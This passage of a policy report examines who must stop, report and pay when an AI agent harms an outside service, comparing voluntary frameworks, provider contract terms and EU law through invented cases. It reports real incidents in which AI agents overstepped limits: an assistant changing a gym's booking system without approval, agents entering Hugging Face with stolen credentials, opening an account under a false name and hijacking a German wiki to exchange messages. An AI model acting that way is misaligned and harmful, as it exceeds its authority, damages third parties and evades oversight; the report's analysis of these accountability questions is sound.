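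The fifth publication, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), comes from six government agencies. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The publication sorts its advice by stage, from design to operation, and marks which parts matter most to developers, vendors and operators. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. They say developers should build in ways to interrupt an agent and return it to an earlier, reliable version. They also say vendors and operators should prepare and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent.

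The agencies also recommend that organisations "clearly assign responsibility and accountability" for errors and harm, but let each organisation choose the person or company responsible. Their advice is easier to apply to an agent that an attacker has taken over than to the jar agent, which was following its instructions as well as its software allowed.

### Who calls the affected service, and who answers when it calls?

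These schemes mainly organise the work of the companies behind the agent. The wholesaler needs to know who will warn it if one of those companies notices the problem first, and who will respond if it reports the problem itself.

| Scheme | Who answers for the agent | Who warns the affected service | Who takes its call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | One party per component, but two share accountability for the most autonomous agents | Nobody named | Nobody named |
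| Cloud Security Alliance | The Agent Owner | The owner, by implication | The owner, by implication |
| Anthropic | Each party, for its own choices | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| IMDA | The deployer | The deployer, by implication | The deployer, by implication |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Whoever the organisation chooses | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The Coalition for Secure AI requires users to report anomalies, platform providers to send notices of incidents on their platforms, and model providers to publish their models' vulnerabilities. These duties help companies in the supply chain inform one another, but none requires anyone to warn the wholesaler. The incident commander has the authority to halt the agent, but the framework does not specify whether this person works for the shop or the agent service. If the commander works for the shop, no one will answer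 the wholesaler's call on Saturday night.

One of the Coalition for Secure AI's own examples has the same gap. A financial firm uses an agent to negotiate contracts with suppliers, and the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept. The coalition divides responsibilities among the platform provider, the application developer and the firm, but leaves out the supplier, which may already have started work.

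IMDA comes closest to describing the wholesaler's problem. Its list of risks includes agents that overwhelm external systems with requests, and its diagram of the companies involved includes "tooling providers", such as those that offer interfaces for software. The wholesaler might count as one because it accepts orders from software. If so, the shop could agree with it in advance on whom to call. Hugging Face was not a tooling provider in July because OpenAI had not chosen it as a tool for the test. IMDA also expects organisations to give an agent's users enough information to hold the organisations accountable, but the wholesaler was not a user.

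In a rare reference to outside systems, an addendum on agentic AI from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies to define accountability with third-party or external systems for data inputs and outputs. This could help settle who is responsible for a bad order sent to another system, but it does not create a duty to warn anyone.

An incident in August 2026 affected people outside the arrangement. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The agency advised individuals to approve and monitor their agents' actions, especially where other people may be affected. It advised online services to look for vulnerabilities in their software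 and check users' identities properly. It did not say who should have told the gym or the customer who lost the place what had happened.

Older security guidance partly fills this gap. CISA and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and Nelson and colleagues recommend keeping a channel open for outside reports. An operator that did both would have someone to take the wholesaler's call. Doing both might also have given OpenAI a tested override and a clearer chain of command in July, but OpenAI would still have had to decide for itself when to warn Hugging Face.

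### Voluntary schemes and the evidence that companies use them

None of the five schemes is itself binding. The Coalition for Secure AI published its framework outside its standards track and leaves penalties and remedies to law, contracts and company policy. The Cloud Security Alliance offers a "practical framework", Anthropic describes its own products and views, and the six agencies make recommendations. Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

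Singapore's framework has the best record of use. MDDI's January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), invited companies to submit case studies, and IMDA's May version incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. One of them, the automation company Dayos, sorts requests to its IT department by risk. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The agent needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is good evidence that a company can set limits on an agent before it acts, but it does not show how well companies respond when an agent causes harm in someone else's system.

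The Coalition for Secure AI lists contributors to and reviewers of its framework, but no adopters. The contributors include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, and the coalition says the framework does not necessarily represent the views of all its members. Contributing is also weak evidence of compliance. For example, IBM's watsonx had no documented way to stop agents when Staufer and colleagues checked it, about five months before the framework appeared. Checking that product again would be a simple test of whether the framework has changed anything.

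## What do the contracts oblige each party to do?

The shop can ignore all of those voluntary frameworks, but it had to accept the agent service's terms before it could use the agent. The agent service had accepted the AI company's terms, and the shop had accepted the wholesaler's when it opened its account. Each contract binds only the two companies that agreed to it, and the wholesaler has no contract with the agent service or the AI company.

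Model providers write their own standard terms, which most customers accept with a click. The clauses discussed here come from the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses and developers. A version dated January 1, 2026 has since replaced it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found the newer version still posted on October 21. According to its summary, the newer version has the same cap on damages and much the same grounds for suspension.

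### Who answers for the agent

The section on "dots and related agentic features" in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, makes users responsible for what these agents do on their behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agents, and must set suitable limits and review the agents' actions. The rule for apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, is similar. Someone who uses an app to request a table on a restaurant's website is "solely responsible" for that action.

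A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's models is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its customers do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the same rule and also leave the customer to decide where a person should review the model's output. Under xAI's agreement for companies that build its Grok models into their products, xAI has no direct contract with those companies' users, and each company is responsible to xAI for its users.

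Each contract therefore moves responsibility one step away from the model provider. If the agent service uses similar terms, the shop will be responsible to it for the 6,000 orders, even though the agent service wrote the faulty retry rule. These terms don't determine what the wholesaler can claim from any of these companies, because it didn't agree to them. Nor do they make the shop better at supervising the agent. A duty to review the agent's actions would have achieved little at PocketOS, because there were only nine seconds in which to do it.

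### A right to suspend, but no duty

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give them rights to suspend customers but no duty to do so. Either company can therefore use those rights, or choose not to, without breaking its contract with the customer. OpenAI is most explicit about this for the outside applications that users reach through ChatGPT, which it "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove.

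OpenAI may suspend a customer to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which includes any use of its services that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm to a third party. That definition is broad enough to cover the jar flood. If the problem comes from one user of the customer's product, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it directly if the customer is slow. OpenAI must try to warn the customer before suspending the whole service and keep the suspension narrow, but it can skip the warning where necessary.

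Anthropic's grounds for suspension are less suited to an accident. It may suspend a customer because of a threat to its own services, a breach of the law or its policies, a large rise in its costs, or the loss of a supplier it needs. Harm to an outsider is not a separate ground. A deliberate attack would almost certainly break Anthropic's policies, but a shop whose agent keeps repeating an ordinary order may not have broken any. However, Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, so it risks little money if it suspends a customer on a mistaken suspicion.

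Google supplies models, hosts other companies' software and sells an enterprise platform for building agents. According to its change log, Google Cloud (2026) added a clause on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension section of its terms in October 2024, and added terms for agentic AI services in April 2025. When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the project's running software and emails the owners. On an older help page, Google warns that it might give no advance notice in a security emergency, and promises to reply to appeals within two business days. Two business days is a long wait for a company like Railway, whose customers lost service after Google suspended its account in May.

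Customers' duties come closer to an obligation to stop an agent. OpenAI's customers must not permit their users to violate other people's rights through its services, and Google Cloud (2025) had a similar rule in its October 2025 acceptable use policy. An agent service that knew about the jar flood and let it continue could breach such a rule. But it would owe this duty to the model provider, not the wholesaler, and the provider might never enforce it.

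A few clauses impose a clearer duty to stop, but they protect the provider. If OpenAI expects a claim that one of its products infringes someone's intellectual property, its customers must promptly follow its reasonable instructions, including to stop using the product. Google Cloud requires customers who install its software to make commercially reasonable efforts to end any unauthorised use of it. Either clause could be adapted to require a party to stop a harmful agent.

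### The terms side by side

Large buyers can negotiate their terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved its own version of the OpenAI agreement on April 30, 2026. The table compares that version with OpenAI's standard text and Anthropic's terms. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider brings a claim, and a cap is the most that one party can owe the other.

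| | OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, US government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers for activity under the account** | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| **When the provider may suspend the service** | Legal requirement, breach of terms, security emergency | Legal requirement, security emergency | Threat to its services, unlawful or prohibited use, legal or cost reasons, loss of a supplier |
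| **Notice of suspension** | In advance where reasonable | In advance where reasonable | Reasonable efforts, no fixed time |
| **Duty to suspend** | None | None | None |
| **What the customer must report** | Unauthorised access, promptly | Unauthorised access, promptly | Compromised account or an attack that may affect the service, promptly |
| **Duty to keep logs of an incident** | None | None | None |
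| **Provider's indemnity** | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| **Customer's indemnity** | Claims related to a breach of terms, its applications or its content | None | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited use |
| **Cap on liability** | 12 months' fees, but not for indemnities or gross negligence | The same, with further exceptions such as fraud | 12 months' fees, but not for indemnities |

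The government removed the customer's indemnity and OpenAI's right to suspend the service for an ordinary breach of terms. It did not get OpenAI to accept a duty to stop a harmful agent, a deadline for reporting one, or a duty to keep logs. This makes sense because a buyer mainly wants its service to continue. A duty to stop a harmful agent would mostly benefit outsiders, who take no part in these negotiations.

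### What the parties have to report

The customer's reporting duties concern the security of the provider's service. In the jar flood, nobody has broken into an account and the agent is using a key the shop gave it, so neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's clause would require a report. Both clauses use the word "promptly" without giving a number of hours.

OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* give advertisers a wider reporting duty than companies that run agents on its models have. Advertisers must promptly report any "security incident" and tell OpenAI if someone's access should be disabled.

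OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to tell customers about a personal data breach "without undue delay". The addendum, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers personal data that OpenAI or its suppliers process for the customer. This does not include the data that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face in July. Even if one of OpenAI's customers had run the agents, the addendum would not have required OpenAI to tell that customer or Hugging Face about the theft.

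An affected service may have a contract with the platform if the two are formally connected. The developer of a ChatGPT app must accept OpenAI's terms for app developers, which require it to promptly report any vulnerability or breach related to its interface. In the matching clause, OpenAI promises reasonable security but doesn't promise to report problems to the developer. If the wholesaler offered its ordering system as an app, it might have to warn OpenAI about an incident without having any right to be warned itself.

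For purchases, OpenAI's terms for agents also require the user to monitor the accounts involved and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. That may help to recover money, but the clause does not mention merchants, and the merchant packing 6,000 boxes of jars also needs to know about the error.

### Confidentiality and missing records

A provider's contract may limit its ability to warn outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the customer's prompts and the model's replies as confidential. OpenAI may share information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party, but only after it has suspended the customer or ended the contract. Anthropic's confidentiality section allows disclosures that the law requires, but has no exception for protecting outsiders. Either company could probably tell the wholesaler that it had stopped an agent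 without revealing any prompts or replies. A careful employee might still want a lawyer's approval first, which could take until Monday.

The terms do even less to preserve evidence. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, though it may keep abusive content. Under Anthropic's terms, each side must promptly destroy the other's confidential information on request, except backup copies and anything the law requires it to keep. So a customer whose agent had damaged another company's system could ask Anthropic to destroy the prompts and replies that showed how the damage happened. OpenAI's data processing addendum makes customers responsible for settings such as how long to keep data, and a shop is unlikely to choose them with an investigation in mind.

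OpenAI's older *Business Terms* required a party that wanted the other to cover a claim to cooperate in the investigation, including by preserving and sharing the relevant prompts and replies. The May 2025 agreement still requires cooperation but no longer mentions preserving or sharing this material.

### Who pays

Both providers protect customers against claims that the provider's services infringe someone's intellectual property. Neither promises to pay if an agent deletes an outsider's files or overwhelms their server. OpenAI's customers owe a much wider indemnity, which covers any outsider's claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer followed every rule. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs or to prohibited use, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract, violation of law or wilful misconduct.

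The caps don't apply to these indemnities. If an agent service has paid OpenAI $30,000 over the past year, it can usually recover no more than that from OpenAI for a fault in OpenAI's service. But if an outsider sues OpenAI over the agent service's product, the agent service may have to cover the whole amount.

The agent service must give OpenAI prompt notice of a claim, which OpenAI defines as legal proceedings that a third party has filed. The wholesaler's phone call on Saturday night would therefore not trigger this duty, but a lawsuit months later would.

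### The jar flood under three contracts

Suppose the agent service has copied OpenAI's main clauses into its contract with the shop, and the AI company notices the flood first. At 23:30 on Saturday, one of its engineers sees thousands of nearly identical requests from a single user identifier.

1. **AI company and agent service.** The AI company may ask the agent service to suspend the shop's account, but it doesn't have to. The engineer sends an email anyway.
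2. **Agent service and shop.** The agent service may suspend the shop and should try to tell it first. It emails the shop, which is closed until Monday, and waits for an answer.
3. **Shop and wholesaler.** When the shop opens on Monday, it has to warn the wholesaler only if the wholesaler's terms require it to.

The warning reached the shop's inbox but not the wholesaler. The agent service could have identified the wholesaler from the web address in every tool call and telephoned it on Saturday night. But the agent service has no contract with the wholesaler that requires this, and it has promised to keep the shop's information confidential.

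The wholesaler has a contract only with the shop. If the wholesaler notices the incident first, the shop could ask the agent service to end the run, but the agent service has not promised to answer within any particular time. The wholesaler can still refuse the key without relying on anyone else's contract.

The shop is likely to bear the costs as well. Suppose the wholesaler loses $40,000 and recovers it from the shop under its terms of use. The shop blames the retry rule and seeks compensation from the agent service, which it has paid $1,200 over the past year. Unless the shop can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, it will recover at most $1,200. If the wholesaler sued the AI company instead, the AI company could recover the cost from the agent service, because the claim relates to the agent service's application. The agent service could then try to recover it from the shop, because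 the shop's instruction to reorder jars counts as customer content.

### The affected service's own terms

The wholesaler's terms of use are the only agreement in this chain between the wholesaler and the deployer. In its analysis of the July incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a breach of a platform's terms may be an affected service's most immediate legal basis for action. It cites GitHub's finding that AISI's agents had broken GitHub's terms.

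Such terms work best when the agent uses the deployer's own account, as in the jar case. If an agent uses a stranger's token, the service's contract is with the stranger. If it opens an account under a false name, as one did in AISI's test, the service may have to argue over whether the deployer accepted its terms. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but the agents got in through other people's accounts and stolen credentials. OpenAI could have broken its own contract with Hugging Face only if that contract covered more than the use of OpenAI's account.

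The wholesaler can improve its position by rewriting its terms before the next incident. It could require every customer that orders through software to name the company running that software and give a phone number that someone answers at night. It could reserve the right to refuse a key without notice. It could also require the customer to authorise its agent service to take the wholesaler's calls and pause the run. This would be especially useful because the agent service could then act without waiting for the shop or worrying about breaking a promise to it.

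### What to put in a contract for an agent

In a separate analysis of Anthropic's July disclosure, Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that begin at a supplier and reach them, including when they have no contract with that supplier. Hugging Face would have been in that position if an OpenAI contractor had run the test. The firm also warns that logs are of little use if nobody reviews them, and recommends deciding in advance who will review them and what will prompt a review.

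In its analysis of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, the firm proposes a test. A company picks one important task it has given an agent and tries to reconstruct what happened from records alone, including the agent's instructions, the credentials it used, the outside systems it contacted and the actions that needed approval. The company should also check which records the agent could edit and which would still exist after 90 days. The firm recommends clear procedures for incidents that affect third parties, but does not say how fast a supplier should give notice or who may stop the agent. The July incidents suggest that a contract should settle both.

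A contract between an agent service and its customer might read:

> Each party will name a person who can be reached at any hour and may stop the agent without asking anyone else. If an organisation reports harm and the details of the report match the agent's records, that person will pause the run within 30 minutes. A party that learns the agent has harmed another organisation's system, or entered it without permission, will tell the other party and that organisation within four hours, even if the cause is still unknown. Both parties will then keep the agent's instructions, model calls, tool calls and access records for one year, where the agent cannot change them, and will refuse requests to delete them unless the law requires deletion. Either party may give the affected organisation the facts it needs to stop the harm, despite any duty of confidentiality in this contract. Each party will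 obtain the same promises from every company it uses to supply or run the agent, and will answer to the other party if one of those companies breaks them.

The first clause turns the right to pause an agent into a duty. OpenAI also now gives its own staff thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause a run. Requiring the details to match the records protects the customer from a complaint invented by a rival. A small shop can't have someone on call all night, but it could name the agent service's on-call engineer as its contact.

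A four-hour deadline is short. In July, Anthropic took four days from the start of its review to notify the organisations it could reach. But a first notice needs only times, accounts and addresses, and the sender can correct it later. A longer deadline would allow more checking but could leave the affected service to work out the attack alone.

Suppliers already pass contractual duties down to their subcontractors. OpenAI's data processing addendum requires it to impose comparable duties on every company that processes customers' personal data for it, and makes OpenAI liable for those companies' failures, within the agreement's limits. Under OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, subcontractors must keep evidence that a customer approved any transfer of its data out of customer-managed systems, and must give OpenAI that evidence on request.

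The fifth clause will be much harder to get from a model provider. A small agent service can't make OpenAI or Anthropic sign its terms, and even the US government did not get a duty to halt. The service could leave the model provider out of that clause and still do most of what the wholesaler needs, because it can end the run itself. It would need the provider's help mainly to find other accounts behind the same activity.

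### What these clauses cannot do for an outsider

Business contracts are often private, so the wholesaler might never learn that the shop and the agent service had made these promises. Even if it did, it might not be able to enforce them. OpenAI's agreement, for example, gives no rights to third parties. If the agent service used the same clause, the wholesaler would gain at most a number to call for help.

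Many legal systems let two companies give an outsider the right to enforce part of their contract. The agent service and the shop could give the wholesaler this right over the first two clauses, so that it could insist on a pause and a warning. Most suppliers would probably refuse, because it would expose them to claims from any organisation their customers' agents might reach. They might agree to a version with a low cap on damages, which would still give them a reason to respond when an affected organisation calls.

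Even the parties to a contract can't enforce it quickly enough to stop an agent. OpenAI and its customers must allow 60 days to settle most disputes informally before starting arbitration, and Anthropic's terms allow 45 days. A court can sometimes order a party to act sooner, but is unlikely to do so at night or on a weekend. A promise to halt an agent within 30 minutes is useful mainly because it gives the company making it a reason to appoint someone responsible and to build and test the stop control.

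Such contracts don't cover every harmful agent. A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own computer may have no agent service or model provider to call, and a thief with a stolen key won't follow the wholesaler's terms. The wholesaler's other customers, whose orders failed all weekend, have a contract with the wholesaler, which may have capped what it owes them, but none with anyone who chose, built or ran the agent.

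## What does European law require of each party?

A law can bind companies that have no contract with one another, so it could protect the wholesaler where the contracts do not. Of the European Union laws discussed here, only the AI Act was written for AI. Older rules on personal data and cybersecurity may matter more during an incident, because they already apply and most have shorter deadlines.

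The jar flood is a poor test of these laws because it involves no personal data and no unauthorised access. In a more serious invented case, a software company in Lyon uses a coding agent from an agent platform in Dublin, and the agent runs on an American company's model. While fixing a bug, the agent finds an old password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to the server of a parcel company in Milan. The agent then copies 40,000 customer records, including names, addresses and delivery notes, into its workspace. The parcel company has 300 employees and no contract with any of the other three companies.

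### The four companies under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate role for an agent platform. The platform counts as the provider of an AI system, and the company that uses the agent is the deployer. If the Lyon company had built the agent itself for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the American company that developed the model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model. The Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, even if it is American.

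The parcel company has none of the roles that carry duties under the Act, and none of the other companies has to warn it. It can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but a complaint is too slow to stop an agent.

### Why most agents are not high-risk

*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, recruitment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

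The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Neither a coding agent sold for ordinary software work nor an agent that orders jars has a high-risk purpose. Either can do serious damage in another company's system, but the Act does not classify agents by how many outside systems they can reach.

A customer can change an agent's classification. If a recruitment agency used the coding agent to rank job applicants, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The Dublin platform would then have to give the agency technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known failures. The platform can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, and most platforms will probably do so in their terms.

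It is still somewhat uncertain which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's guidelines on classifying them were still a draft when the EU published its amendments to the Act in July 2026.

### What the high-risk duties would add

If the agent were high-risk, two companies would have a legal duty to stop it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and deployers. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching more customers, but only disabling it would stop an agent that is already running. The duty depends on a breach of the Act, so an agent that meets every requirement could cause damage without triggering it.

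The deployer's duty is better suited to an emergency. Under Article 26, if using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay". After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must file the provider's incident report itself.

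Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not require this, so the law would make evidence of an incident more likely to survive.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It need not commit a supplier to halt an agent or be available at night. Free open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine, which under Article 99 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A large model provider therefore has a reason to negotiate with a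 small platform, at least about high-risk systems.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Copying personal data could fall under the last category. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

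The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If one company developed both the model and the system, it usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If their agents were high-risk, OpenAI would report on ChatGPT Agent to the AI Office, while HubSpot would report on Breeze to national authorities. The authority has seven days to take measures, which may help with a dangerous product but would be far too late for an agent that is copying files.

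A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It can still stop the agent at once, but should preserve the version that caused the harm.

### Dates that moved, and guidelines in draft

These duties to stop an agent do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 20, 25 and 26 from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product safety laws.

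Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current rule, under which every provision not on a list of exceptions has applied since August 2, 2026. The article that determines which systems are high-risk is on that list, so although Article 73 is formally in force, there is probably no system to which it can apply until December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers change their agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

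The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template on September 26, 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that comments were due by November 7 and that the final version should apply from August 2, 2026. The draft was the latest version that could be confirmed in early December 2026, so companies should treat its definitions as provisional.

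### The model provider's reports

One AI Act duty already applies to incidents with ordinary agents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The systemic-risk category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

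Article 55 has no fixed deadline, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Model providers can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The time for a first report depends on the harm and starts when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
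- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the copied parcel records counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the American company would have five days to send its first report, though a single login with an old password might not count. The code also asks providers to tell outsiders where they can report incidents, which could at least give the parcel company a contact.

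Providers must reduce systemic risks, but neither Article 55 nor the code requires them to stop a particular agent when someone reports harm. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power intended for dangerous models rather than for one misbehaving agent.

OpenAI's reports so far show how much depends on the provider's own judgement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. It concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived. It is therefore unclear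 whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so cautious companies may report more than reluctant ones. To encourage reporting, the Commission states in its template for these models that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

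### Do the rules cover a test that goes wrong?

In October 2026, the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation and doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

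The doubt comes from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that its July evaluation was this kind of work. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did act in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory to collect data, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial at Hugging Face.

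Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if every event during development were exempt. The exclusion would also be a weak defence for testing a model that customers can already use. The dispute matters most to laboratories. The coding agent in the parcel case is a commercial product in ordinary use, so its suppliers could not rely on the exclusion.

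### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the copied records whether or not AI was involved. The parcel company is the controller of its customers' data, because it decides why and how to use that data. If a hosting company runs the server, it is a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them directly. Delivery notes can reveal when a house is empty, so the parcel company might have to write to some or all of its 40,000 customers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring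 notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

The Lyon company is not the parcel company's processor, so it has no duty under this rule to report the breach to the parcel company. If it had been maintaining the parcel company's website and the agent had taken the records during that work, it would probably be a processor and would have to report the breach immediately. The legal duty to warn the victim can therefore depend on whether the two companies already had a business relationship.

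Once the Lyon company knows it holds the records, it probably has duties of its own as a controller, such as keeping them secure and not using them. It should isolate the copy and contact the parcel company before deleting anything, because the copy shows which customers are affected.

### Cybersecurity reports

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, covers parcel companies with at least 50 employees. A covered company must send the national response team or authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notice. If the parcel company discovers the copying at 10:00 on Tuesday, its early warning is due by 10:00 on Wednesday, and its fuller notice and data protection notice are due by 10:00 on Friday.

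The response team should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and offer practical advice if the company asks. It can also contact its counterparts in France and Ireland. If the logs contain only a network address, this may be the parcel company's best chance of finding the agent.

NIS2 may also cover the Dublin platform if it counts as a cloud or managed service provider. But the reporting duty applies to incidents that significantly affect a company's own services, so if the platform ran normally while its agent copied someone else's data, it probably has nothing to report under NIS2.

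The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces the NIS2 reports with stricter ones for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The firm must also inform clients whose financial interests are affected.

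DORA also requires that if a bank used the coding agent, its contract with the platform would have to commit the platform to helping during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The platform would owe this help only to the bank, so the parcel company could not demand it. A kitchenware shop using the agent would have no such right under DORA.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and one on an incident is due a month after the fuller notice. The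 maker must also inform affected users.

A coding agent that customers install on their computers is such a product, while one that runs only as a website may not be. In the parcel case, the agent used a working password, so there was probably no flaw to report. If it had exploited a flaw in the parcel company's server software, the software's maker might have had to warn the parcel company as one of its users. JFrog, which made the flawed package server in the OpenAI incident, might likewise have to warn its users if that incident happened today. But the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is unclear whether that includes an agent whose operator meant no harm.

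### The deadlines together

In the table, "authority" means the regulator responsible under each law. The last column applies the rules to the coding agent.

| Rule and start date | Who must stop what | Who must tell whom | By when | In the parcel case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 20** (December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a high-risk system | Provider tells distributors and deployers, and the authority if there is a risk | Immediately | Does not apply |
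| **AI Act, Article 26** (same dates) | Deployer suspends a high-risk system that poses a risk | Deployer tells provider and authority | Without undue delay, or immediately after a serious incident | Does not apply |
| **AI Act, Article 73** (August 2026, but probably no effect before December 2027) | No duty to stop | Provider tells authority or AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Does not apply |
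| **AI Act, Article 55** (August 2025) | No duty to stop a particular agent | Model provider tells AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies if the incident is serious |
| **Code of Practice** (voluntary) | No duty to stop a particular agent | Model provider tells AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Five days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **GDPR, processor** (May 2018) | Processor secures the data it handles | Processor tells controller | Without undue delay | Applies to the parcel company's host |
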